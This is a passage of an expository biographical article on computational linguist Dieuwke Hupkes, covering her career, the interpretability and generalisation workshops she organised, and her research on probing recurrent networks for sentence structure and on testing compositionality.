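# Dieuwke Hupkes: from doctoral research in Amsterdam to Meta FAIR

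## Career and workshop organising, from physics to Meta

Dieuwke Hupkes is a Dutch computational linguist and a research scientist at Meta. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the study and development of computer systems that handle human language. She received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam in 2020 with a thesis on how neural networks represent sentence structure. Since then she has mainly studied how well these networks handle language unlike their training examples, and how to test this. She has also helped organise at least seven workshops on these subjects.

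### Some terms

A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are close to the right ones, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict words from the words around or before them.

Most of Hupkes's doctoral work concerns recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state at each step. That internal state is the hidden state, a list of numbers in which the network keeps what it has read so far. For the simplest kind, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, gives the step from one word to the next as

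$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers representing the current word, and $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ are the hidden states before and after that word. Training sets the values of $W$, $U$ and $b$, and $\tanh$ keeps every result between −1 and 1. Everything the network can use about the earlier words must be in $h_{t-1}$, so that is where to check whether the network has recorded, for example, that the subject of the sentence was plural.

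Simple recurrent networks have trouble with words that depend on each other across a long gap, because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, has a second list of numbers to deal with this, the memory cell $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1. A unit keeps its value unchanged across any number of words as long as its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with two gates and no separate memory cell. Hupkes used both designs and found that neither was consistently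 better.

Interpretability and generalisation also recur throughout her career. Interpretability is research into what a trained network represents and how it computes its output. It is needed because a network's weights usually have no evident meaning, whereas a parameter in an older grammar model might be the probability that a certain word has more than one dependent to its left. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that differ from those seen in training.

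### From physics to language

Hupkes took her bachelor's degree in physics and astrophysics. As a doctoral student, she told the University of Amsterdam in an interview that she had picked physics largely because she expected it to be hard. She did well, but came to think that her real talent was for the underlying structure of problems, and a chance meeting with someone who worked in logic led her to switch fields. *Dieuwke Hupkes*, an alumni record from the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), lists her in the Master of Logic from 2011 to 2013. She found the switch hard at first and remembered sitting in class without understanding what a negation was, since a proof in physics mostly meant rewriting equations.

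She also arrived with almost no programming experience. The final project in her first NLP course, taught by Khalil Sima'an, was a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Her project partner wrote the code and she wrote the report. They got a high mark, but she felt bad about it and confessed to Sima'an. He let her pass on the promise that she would program a parser later in her life, and she did so within the year. In the next course, taught by Willem (Jelle) Zuidema, she got stuck on an early assignment and tried to drop out, but Zuidema talked her into staying. Hupkes thanks both men at length in her thesis and writes that she might have given up without them.

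Her master's thesis already dealt with compositionality, the principle that an expression's meaning is determined by the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Hupkes writes in *Research* that she aimed to establish from data how compositional translation is, given a grammatical analysis of which words depend on which. She then worked, before her doctorate, for CREATE, a digital humanities project, where she used parallel Bible texts from different periods to develop software that labels each word of seventeenth-century Dutch as a noun, a verb and so on. She presented the main findings in 2016 at LREC, a conference on language resources, but felt that she had left the project not quite finished.

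### The parser that turned into a study of neural networks

Hupkes began the doctorate in 2015 at the ILLC, with Zuidema as supervisor and Rens Bod as second supervisor. The Dutch research council funded it through a grant to Language in Interaction, a consortium that aimed to get different disciplines to work together. The project was titled "Building a neural parser". Hupkes wanted a parser that extracted meaning, was plausible as a model of the brain, and combined neural networks with what linguists already knew about sentence structure.

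Hupkes planned first to find out how and why the existing models of sentence processing worked. Most of these were symbolic, meaning they contained explicit categories and rules. She would then build new models and gradually remove the built-in assumptions of discrete time steps, discrete grammatical categories and sentence trees supplied in advance. She meant to test the new models on large collections of analysed sentences such as the Penn Treebank.

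The plan failed early because Hupkes could not understand or adjust neural models as she could symbolic ones, so she had no good way to put linguistic knowledge into them. In the interview with the University of Amsterdam, she called it "a bit overambitious" to build a neural parser before anyone understood what neural models were doing. Many other researchers had tried to improve networks with expert knowledge, but the large gains of those years came from bigger training sets, better training algorithms and new network designs. Hupkes admits in her thesis that she sometimes found this disappointing.

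Researchers typically trained early neural models of language on fewer than a hundred sentences. By the late 2010s, a network could learn from large amounts of real text and get a good deal of grammar right. Hupkes asked whether such a network could help explain how people process language. She thought it could, provided that it resembled the human system in some relevant respect, that it behaved as people do on the phenomenon in question, and that researchers could find out how it produced that behaviour. Very little existed for finding this out, so she spent much of her doctorate making tools for it. The best known is the diagnostic classifier, a simple model that she trained to predict a hypothesised quantity from a network's hidden states.

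She had to defend her use of neural networks to both linguists and neuroscientists. Linguists did not see why anyone would give up transparent symbolic models for black boxes, and neuroscientists thought artificial networks were too unlike real brains to be informative. She replied to the linguists that she liked symbolic models too, but that a brain has no obvious means of storing rules or symbols, so even a perfect symbolic description of language would not explain how a brain could implement it. She agreed with the neuroscientists about most of the differences, but maintained that artificial networks, like brains, have no explicit store of rules, and that recurrent networks, like people, have to process a sentence in order as it arrives.

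In the second half of that answer, Hupkes explains why she stayed with recurrent networks after transformers appeared in 2017. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate all the words of an input to one another, rather than processing them step by step as a recurrent network does. She argues that this gives up the temporal side of human language processing. Her argument is sound if the goal is to explain how people process language. But transformers were by then beating recurrent networks in most applied areas, as she acknowledges, so her findings about recurrent networks would not automatically hold for the systems that the rest of the field was adopting.

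Later in her doctorate, Hupkes's focus shifted towards generalisation. She told the University of Amsterdam that networks seemed able to do almost anything, but on closer inspection did not do it the way humans do. This difference hardly matters for many applications, but it matters a lot if the network is supposed to explain something about people. She had therefore begun looking for ways to give networks learning biases that would make them generalise more like humans. She thought this fitted the project's original title well.

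### ELLIS, Facebook and a complaint about industry

Hupkes submitted her thesis on 24 January 2020 and defended it on 17 June, partly online, according to *About me*, the news page on her site. She had earlier doubted whether she wanted to stay in research, and in the thesis she credits her joint projects with Elia Bruni, another NLP researcher, with changing her mind. She also wrote there that she hoped to return to the ILLC one day as permanent staff.

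After her defence, Hupkes first worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the Amsterdam unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. When Iris Proff interviewed her for the ILLC's blog a week after the defence, she had already done an internship at Facebook, where she could run analyses in a few days that would have taken months at the university. Proff (2020), in *Lightening up the black box*, lists other attractions of a company job, including freedom from teaching, bureaucracy, and worries about funding or temporary contracts. Hupkes did not necessarily object to industry leading the way in AI, but she complained that it was "currently not giving back much in terms of education". She proposed that people in industry teach university courses and that companies fund more PhD positions, since they had both the money and the expertise. She also hoped to help bridge the gap between industry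 and academia.

Her proposals would help train new researchers but would not reduce the gap in computing power that she had noticed as an intern. A student on a company-funded PhD could still need months for what an employee does in days.

Five months after the interview, on 7 December 2020, Hupkes started as a research scientist in the Paris office of Facebook AI Research, now Meta FAIR. She was a guest on Sean Welleck's podcast, The Thesis Review, in November 2021, and the episode notes still described her as scientific manager of the Amsterdam ELLIS unit as well as a scientist at Facebook. She also kept publishing with university researchers. Meta AI's *Dieuwke Hupkes* lists a 2021 paper on German plurals with Verna Dankers, then at the University of Edinburgh. Her later work at the company includes a broad review of generalisation research, published in 2023, and the evaluation of Llama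 3, a family of language models that Meta described in 2024.

Hupkes became an ELLIS Scholar, one of the network's membership titles, on 14 October 2024, according to a newer version of her *About me* page. Her ELLIS directory entry, *Dieuwke Hupkes*, still listed Meta as her affiliation in August 2026, and there was no public sign of a move as of early December 2026.

### The workshops

Workshops in NLP are mostly one-day meetings alongside a large conference, with their own call for papers and their own reviewers. Hupkes joined the organisers of one such series, BlackboxNLP, for its second edition, on 1 August 2019 in Florence. Its subject was interpretability. In the call, ACL's *BlackboxNLP 2019* (2019), the organisers observed that neural networks had made NLP systems more accurate, typically at the cost of understanding them. They wanted to bring together people from machine learning,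 psychology, linguistics and neuroscience who were trying to look inside. (The ACL is the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body.)

Researchers could submit either finished, unpublished work of up to eight pages, which was reviewed anonymously, or a two-page abstract on work in progress or work published elsewhere. The suggested topics included testing networks on small artificial languages and decoding information from their internal states, and the organisers cited earlier papers by Hupkes as examples of both. They also asked for work on how to tell whether an analysis is valid. Hupkes was one of the four editors of the *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and colleagues, 2019).

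Hupkes co-organised the Lorentz Center's *Compositionality in Brains and Machines* (2019), which began four days after the Florence meeting and ran from 5 to 9 August in Leiden. It was open to people who had been invited or had registered. The University of Amsterdam's *Classic papers defining compositionality*, an informal reading list with comments, probably belongs to this meeting, although it does not name one. Its suggestions range from philosophy to neuroscience to recent machine learning. One contributor remarks that people tend to mean different things by compositionality, and hopes that everyone will arrive ready to define it. Hupkes was taking up the same problem in her own research at the time.

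The 2020 edition of BlackboxNLP took place online, kept the two kinds of submission and added a "shared interpretation mission" (BlackboxNLP, 2020). The workshop had grown by 2021. Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop*, report 41 archival papers and eight abstracts, plus two archival papers through a separate reviewing system. Zuidema was among the invited speakers. The 2022 edition was the last for which Hupkes appears as an organiser. Besides looking inside existing models, the organisers now asked how to define and measure the properties that an interpretable model should have, and how to build models that have more of them (BlackboxNLP, 2022).

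Hupkes then helped start GenBench, a workshop on generalisation, which first met in Singapore on 6 December 2023. The organisers wrote in GenBench (2023) that nearly everyone in NLP wants models that generalise well, but that researchers had not agreed on what this involves or how to test it, which made results from different groups hard to compare. They wanted to get the different expert communities talking and to set up a shared platform of tests that a larger community would create and select.

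In line with these aims, the call invited ordinary research and opinion papers, including papers on why generalisation does or does not matter in the era of large language models. People could also contribute to a "collaborative benchmarking task" by submitting a test: a new dataset, a new way of dividing an old one into training and test items, or a task that a model has to pick up from examples in its input. Each test had to come with details of the data, model preparation and scoring, and with a paper that justified the test and tried it on a few models. The organisers wanted tests whose items differ systematically from the training items. In the usual set-up both come from the same pool, so a high score is weak evidence about anything outside it. The prize for best data went to Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza for work on whether multilingual models are consistent about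 facts across languages.

For the second edition, in Miami on 16 November 2024, the organisers limited the benchmarking task to large language models. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2024) explain in *GenBench 2024* that the training texts of these models are enormous and often not public, which makes it hard to tell whether a test item is new to the model. The organisers accepted 11 archival papers in the main track and nine abstracts, but only two archival papers for the benchmarking task, a small number for a platform meant to rely on contributions from a whole community.

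Most of Hupkes's co-organisers worked at universities or research institutes, and only a few worked at companies, including Google and Amazon. Several returned from one workshop to the next. For 2019, the co-organisers counted here are her fellow editors.

| Workshop | With Hupkes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP 2019 | Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała, Yonatan Belinkov | Linzen and colleagues |
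| BlackboxNLP 2020 | Afra Alishahi, Yonatan Belinkov, Grzegorz Chrupała, Yuval Pinter, Hassan Sajjad | BlackboxNLP |
| BlackboxNLP 2021 | Jasmijn Bastings, Yonatan Belinkov, Emmanuel Dupoux, Mario Giulianelli, Yuval Pinter, Hassan Sajjad | Bastings and colleagues |
| BlackboxNLP 2022 | Jasmijn Bastings, Yonatan Belinkov, Yanai Elazar, Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe | BlackboxNLP |
| GenBench 2023 | Verna Dankers, Khuyagbaatar Batsuren, Koustuv Sinha, Amirhossein Kazemnejad, Christos Christodoulopoulos, Ryan Cotterell, Elia Bruni | GenBench |
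| GenBench 2024 | Verna Dankers, Khuyagbaatar Batsuren, Amirhossein Kazemnejad, Christos Christodoulopoulos, Mario Giulianelli, Ryan Cotterell | Hupkes and colleagues |

Some company money reached students through workshops. Google and Microsoft paid for travel grants at BlackboxNLP in 2019, and Amazon gave GenBench $10,000 in 2024 for travel awards and prizes. These sums are small compared with the cost of the PhD positions Hupkes had asked for.

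BlackboxNLP has run every year since it began. The ninth edition was scheduled for 28 October 2026 at a conference in Budapest, and Hupkes is not among the organisers listed in BlackboxNLP (2026). The 2019 question about valid analyses now has its own track. In the call, ACL (2026), the organisers ask for attempts to reproduce well-known interpretability results, because some popular methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. GenBench seems to have stopped, at least for now. In April 2026 the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, had proceedings from only 2023 and 2024 under *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)*.

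## How recurrent networks represent sentence structure: the doctoral work

In her thesis, Hupkes asks whether neural networks can serve as explanatory models of human language processing. She sets three conditions: the network has to resemble the human system (architectural similarity), it has to behave as people do (behavioural similarity), and researchers have to be able to find out how it works (interpretability). She argues for architectural similarity on general grounds, but the other two conditions required experiments. Most of these concern hierarchical structure, the nesting of phrases inside other phrases. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", for example, the verb agrees with "boys", not the closer noun "car", because "near the car" is a phrase inside the subject.

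### Sums as a small language

Hupkes began with an artificial language, because a network might get natural sentences right through some shortcut that nobody has thought of. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used a language that Sara Veldhoen had introduced in her master's thesis. Its words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the opening and closing brackets. Its sentences are arithmetic expressions with brackets, and the meaning of a sentence is the result of the calculation.

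They trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs to read such sums one word at a time and output the result. Each hidden state had only 15 units. The training sums contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, with 3,000 examples of each length. Most GRUs also handled lengths that were not in the training data, up to nine numbers, though their errors grew slowly with length. The simple networks did worse, and three of them learned no structure.

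There are at least two ways to work out 5 − (2 − 3) from left to right. A recursive strategy stores the 5 and the minus sign when the bracket opens, computes 2 − 3 = −1, and then retrieves the 5 to get 5 − (−1) = 6. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total, going from 5 to 5 − 2 = 3 and then to 3 + 3 = 6, because the minus before the bracket turns the minus inside it into a plus. This strategy never has to store an earlier result, but it must remember whether it is adding or subtracting, which the study calls the mode, and restore the earlier mode when a bracket closes.

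| Word just read | 5 | − | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive: current result | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Cumulative: running total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Both strategies give 6, so the network's answer doesn't show which one it follows. Plots of single units gave some hints. For example, two units changed sharply whenever the mode switched, but one of them hardly affected the answer. Such plots also miss anything that several units encode together.

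The diagnostic classifier was meant to solve this problem. The researchers ran the trained network on many sums and saved the hidden state $h_t$ after each word. They labelled each state with the value that one strategy requires at that point, and fitted a simple linear model to predict the label:

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

The fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, not the network. The researchers then repeated it with the values of the other strategy. If the network keeps a running total, the cumulative values should be easier to read off its hidden states than the recursive values.

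For the best GRU, the classifier's predictions on 5,000 sums of nine numbers had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Another classifier for the same GRU predicted the mode correctly 98 to 100% of the time on sums of up to five numbers and 93% of the time on sums of nine.

The match was excellent for sums that nest to the left, such as ((5 − 2) − 3), but poor for sums that nest to the right, such as (5 − (2 − 3)). This weakens the evidence, because the two strategies give identical values at every word of a purely left-nested sum, so a good fit there cannot show which one the network uses. They differ only when a bracket opens after a number, as it does in right-nested sums. The GRUs also made much larger errors on these sums. Hupkes and colleagues therefore concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative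 strategy. In her thesis, Hupkes describes the network as taking a shortcut by counting the embedded minus signs, which does not require an elaborate memory.

### What a classifier's success proves

Several other groups independently proposed similar techniques at about the same time, and many researchers now call such classifiers probes. The main objection to probes is that the network may not use the information they decode. The classifier may have computed that information itself, or the network may carry it without it affecting the output.

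*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example of a classifier that does the work by itself. A probe for parts of speech could learn that "walk" goes with "verb", as if from a dictionary, even if the network had not analysed the word's role in the sentence at all. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and training the same kind of probe on these labels. The network cannot have learned them, so any success is the probe's own. The measure of interest is then the difference, called selectivity:

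$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural network probes and had similar accuracy, which supports Hupkes's choice of linear classifiers.

The control task has also been disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build them. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in real text it can be either. The best way to do the control task is therefore simply to memorise each word's label, which makes it rather different from the task it is supposed to calibrate.

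Hupkes suggests another safeguard in her thesis: comparing rival hypotheses, as the arithmetic study did, instead of relying on the accuracy of a single classifier. A classifier that did the sums itself should have predicted the values for both strategies about equally well, unless one set is much easier to compute from scratch.

Researchers still use probes and this kind of check in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, presents selectivity as the way to tell whether high accuracy reflects the network or the probe. Researchers also adapt the controls to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from one of these steps will work when the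 researchers patch it into the model. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was about 0.28 for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for another, Qwen 2.5 7B.

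Controls like these can show when a probe computes the information itself instead of reading it from the network. But to find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Hupkes and her co-authors did this in their studies of number agreement.

### Correcting the network in mid-sentence

Number agreement is the match between a singular or plural subject and its verb. To test it, researchers give a language model the start of a sentence and check whether it assigns a higher probability to the right form of the verb than to the wrong one. The hard cases have an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs in number from the subject, like "car" in "the boys near the car greet". Hupkes and her colleagues mostly studied one LSTM, which Kristina Gulordava and others had trained to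 predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It has two layers of 650 units each and had no specific training on agreement.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained diagnostic classifiers to predict from an LSTM's internal states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They trained a separate classifier for the hidden state, memory cell and three gates of each of the two layers, ten in all. The classifier for the second layer's memory cell did best. It was right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM went on to choose the correct verb, and 65% on those where it chose the wrong one.

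They then trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the other positions. A classifier trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, while those trained between the subject and the verb worked fairly well on one another's positions. The network seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way between there and the verb. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers' accuracy was already low at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. This was unexpected because the attractor had seemed the likely cause of the errors.

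Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at the subject. They paused the LSTM there, let a classifier predict the number, and computed the error $E$ between this prediction and the correct number. They shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that reduced the error, did the same for the memory cell, and let the LSTM read on:

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

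The LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions, in which each word was replaced by a random word of the same grammatical type. The probabilities of other words hardly changed. The ordinary test set had only 41 sentences, so the LSTM got just three more right. The nonsense set is better evidence because it had 369 sentences, of which the LSTM got about 18 more right. The intervention requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it is not a practical way to improve a model. But it does show that the LSTM's choice of verb depends at least partly on the information the classifier had found, which answers the objection to probes in this case.

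### Two units that carry number

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see which behaviour depends on it, and it does not need a classifier. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero one at a time and repeated the agreement test for each, on generated sentences with 600 examples per condition.

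Only two units had a drastic effect when removed. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, roughly the level of guessing. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Neither was essential when the verb directly followed the subject.

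The units work much as the LSTM equations would suggest. The input gate opens at the subject to let its number into the memory cell, then closes to keep out the attractor's. The forget gate stays open, which preserves the stored number until the verb. To find out what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that encode how deeply a word is nested in the sentence. One of these, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb and drops off right afterwards. Its exceptionally strong connections to the gates of both number units keep them storing the number while it is active.

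Ten other units also encode number, but they switch to the number of each new noun. They are therefore enough for short sentences but don't help when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. A probe could read number from either kind of unit, whereas the ablations show which units matter for which sentences. The role of unit 1150 is also evidence that the network doesn't rely only on shortcuts such as copying the number of the most recent noun.

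This mechanism led to a prediction about people. If so few units carry grammatical number over long distances, the network should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once, as in "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids". Here "son … avoids" is the outer pair and "girl … loves" is the inner one. The units are still storing the number of "son" when "girl" appears, so the network should make errors on the inner verb.

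Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They first checked that the mechanism was not unique to one network. In an existing Italian LSTM and 19 newly trained ones, removing just two units reduced average accuracy to chance for plural subjects with a singular attractor. They then gave sentences of this type to the LSTM and to 61 native speakers, who read them word by word on a screen and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake.

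People and the LSTM both made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. In the hardest sentences, the LSTM did worse than chance on the inner verb because it usually made that verb agree with the outer subject, while people did slightly better than chance. Increasing the distance between the inner subject and its verb significantly increased the LSTM's errors but not people's.

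The researchers suggest that the difference may be one of degree, and that people may handle two such pairs but fail at three. They did not test this. The comparison is also imperfect because the LSTM had to choose between two verb forms, while people had to spot a wrong one. The shared pattern of errors is weak evidence that people use a similar mechanism.

### Jaap Jumelet, "any" and the default choices

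Hupkes and Jaap Jumelet, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, studied negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation or something similar nearby. For example, we can say "he didn't buy any books" but not "he did buy any books". To handle these words correctly, a network has to connect "any" to the negation and identify the negation's scope, the stretch of the sentence in which it permits "any".

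In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) collected over 112,000 book sentences in which a negative word permits "any" or a related word such as "anything". They made variants without the negation, with "some" in place of "any", or with both changes, and compared the probabilities that Gulordava's LSTM assigned to each version. They needed the variants with "some" because removing a negation tends to make a sentence less probable anyway. The LSTM strongly favoured "any" after a negation and "some" without one, but the effect weakened with distance. In almost half of the sentences, "any" came only two positions after the negation.

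They also trained a diagnostic classifier to label each word as before, inside or after the scope, or as the negation or the "any" word itself. It labelled 89.7% of words correctly, compared with 72.5% for a baseline classifier that used summed word representations without the LSTM. The baseline partly addresses the objection to probes, because it shows how much of the task is possible without the network's processing of the sentence.

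Jumelet's next study with Hupkes and Zuidema used a method that does not require training a classifier. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu had introduced in 2018, splits each hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part $\gamma_t$ that comes from everything else. The scores $z_t$ for the possible next words then split in the same way:

$$z_t = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b_d$$

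$D$ holds the weights of the output layer and $b_d$ its constants. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) generalised the method in *Analysing Neural Language Models* so that researchers can choose which interactions inside the network count towards $\beta_t$. This also made it possible to isolate the intercepts, the constants that the network adds at every step regardless of the words. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form scored higher.

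| Example | Whole network | Subject only | Intercepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

With only the intercepts, the LSTM nearly always picks the singular. Singular is therefore its default, and it needs information from the subject to pick a plural. This is the default even though the plural verbs in the test were over five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones.

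The same happened with gender, in sentences like "the father likes the woman, because he/she". The intercepts alone always favoured "he". When both people in the sentence were unambiguously female, the whole network ranked "he" above "she" in only 1.2% of cases. That rose to 84.6% when both had stereotypically female job titles, such as "nurse". Such titles were usually not enough to make "she" the more likely pronoun, although stereotypically male titles did count as evidence for "he".

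The exact numbers depend on how the method divides credit, which it can only do approximately. Jumelet and colleagues discovered after peer review that a technical choice in the original method gave the intercepts too much weight. Without the intercepts' interactions, the LSTM's accuracy on the simplest singular sentences was 7.7% before the correction and 69.7% after it. The LSTM still defaults to the singular after the correction, but how strongly is uncertain.

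### The thesis's answer

Hupkes concludes that recurrent networks can capture interesting aspects of hierarchical structure, but do not always process it the way researchers intended. The arithmetic networks got good results with a shortcut, and her work on compositionality led to a similar conclusion. She leaves open whether the tests are too weak or researchers were wrong about what correct processing requires.

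She also acknowledges the limits of her methods. A diagnostic classifier can only test a hypothesis the researcher already has. Ablation needs carefully designed sentences, and it cannot search for groups of units that work together because there are too many combinations. Contextual decomposition relies on approximations and would be hard to extend to transformers. She therefore recommends confirming the results of one method with another, as she and her colleagues did for number agreement.

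Judged by Hupkes's three conditions, the thesis makes a good case for interpretability, at least for small networks and simple phenomena. Its case for behavioural similarity is less complete, because most of the experiments compare networks with the rules of grammar rather than with people. She lists using recurrent networks to explain language processing as future work.

Hupkes also discusses the social impact of interpretability, although it was not her original motive. She argues that when the public uses applications built on neural networks, it can be important to know how these networks reason and whether they encode unwanted biases. Her example is the gender study, which Jumelet and colleagues thought might help explain why existing methods for removing bias seemed to work only superficially. If a preference for "he" is built into a network's intercepts, removing gender from its representations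 of words like "doctor" and "nurse" will leave that preference in place.

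## Testing compositionality with Elia Bruni and Verna Dankers

Compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression follows from its parts and the way they combine, would explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. Researchers have disputed whether neural networks can also work this way ever since Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published a famous argument against it in 1988. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They argued that people have it because their minds combine structured symbols, and that a network without such symbols would be very unlikely to acquire it. Some researchers also think that a lack of compositionality is one reason networks need so much more data than people, according to the review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern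 artificial neural networks* (2019).

The argument revived when Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to turn into sequences of actions. In the 2018 version of their paper, the networks did almost perfectly on a random selection of new commands. They did very badly when the commands required longer sequences of actions than in training, or when a word they had only seen on its own was combined with others.

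### Showing a network where to look

Hupkes took up the problem with Elia Bruni, then a colleague at the ILLC. In *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018) suspected that networks fail because they can't tell useful patterns from accidental ones. For example, in "the man with the hat walks in the park", "walks in the park" is a reusable unit, but "hat walks in" is not, however often it occurs. So during training they showed the network which part of the input to use at each step.

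They mainly used a task in which the network applies lookup tables, which arbitrarily pair each of the eight three-digit binary strings with another. Given "001 t2 t1", the network looks up 001 in table t2 to get 000, then looks that up in t1 to get 011, and it has to output all three strings. The tables are easy to memorise, so the only real difficulty is learning that longer inputs require applying them one after another.

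The networks had an attention mechanism, which spreads a total weight of 1 over the input items each time the network produces an output. Attentive guidance adds a penalty to the usual training error when this weight is in the wrong place:

$$\text{penalty} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log w_t$$

$T$ is the number of outputs, and $w_t$ is the weight the network gives at step $t$ to the item it should be using. The penalty is zero if that weight is always 1 and grows as the weight shrinks. In the example, the right items are 001, then t2, then t1.

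Without guidance, networks of every size learned the training items almost perfectly but averaged at most 30% accuracy on the held-out items. Guided networks were nearly perfect when only the starting string was new, and also did well on pairs of tables never seen together in training. They did slightly worse with tables they had only seen on their own. On longer chains of tables, their attention became less focused and their accuracy fell quickly. When the researchers supplied the correct attention, accuracy was almost always perfect, even on very long chains, so the networks' main difficulty was producing that attention themselves.

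These results are good evidence that an ordinary recurrent network can represent a compositional solution, but that the usual training doesn't lead to it. However, someone who already knows the solution has to provide the attention pattern, which is often impossible for real tasks. In *Transcoding compositionally* (2019), Kris Korrel, Hupkes, Dankers and Bruni introduced a network design that could solve the lookup tables without being given this pattern. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) compared the internal workings of guided and unguided networks. In guided networks, small groups of well-connected units were responsible for specific functions, and 26 units were enough for a perfect solution.

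### Five tests instead of one

Verna Dankers and Mathijs Mul, both at the University of Amsterdam, joined Hupkes and Bruni for a more general study. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they argued that the dispute had lasted partly because people meant different things by compositionality. The principle by itself rules out almost nothing, because someone could treat every sentence as a single part with its own memorised meaning without violating it. It is also a principle about languages and does not specify what would make a speaker or a network compositional. The researchers therefore collected five ideas from linguistics and philosophy and designed a separate test for each.

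They applied the tests to an artificial task called PCFG SET, after the probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) that generates its inputs. Each input consists of functions and the strings of letters to apply them to, and the correct output is the resulting string. There are ten functions, including "copy", "reverse" and "echo", which repeats the last letter. One input is:

`append swap F G H , repeat I J`

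"Swap" exchanges the first and last letters, so "swap F G H" gives H G F. "Repeat I J" gives I J I J. "Append" joins the two, so the output is H G F I J I J.

The researchers generated about 100,000 examples and matched their lengths and depths of nesting to those of English sentences. They never used the same string of letters twice, to discourage memorisation. They trained an LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a convolutional network, which builds its representation by repeatedly combining neighbouring items.

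To test systematicity, they removed four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat", from the training data and put at least one of these pairs in every test item. The training data still included each function in other combinations. To test productivity, the ability to handle unfamiliar lengths, they trained the networks on items with at most eight functions and tested them on items with at least nine.

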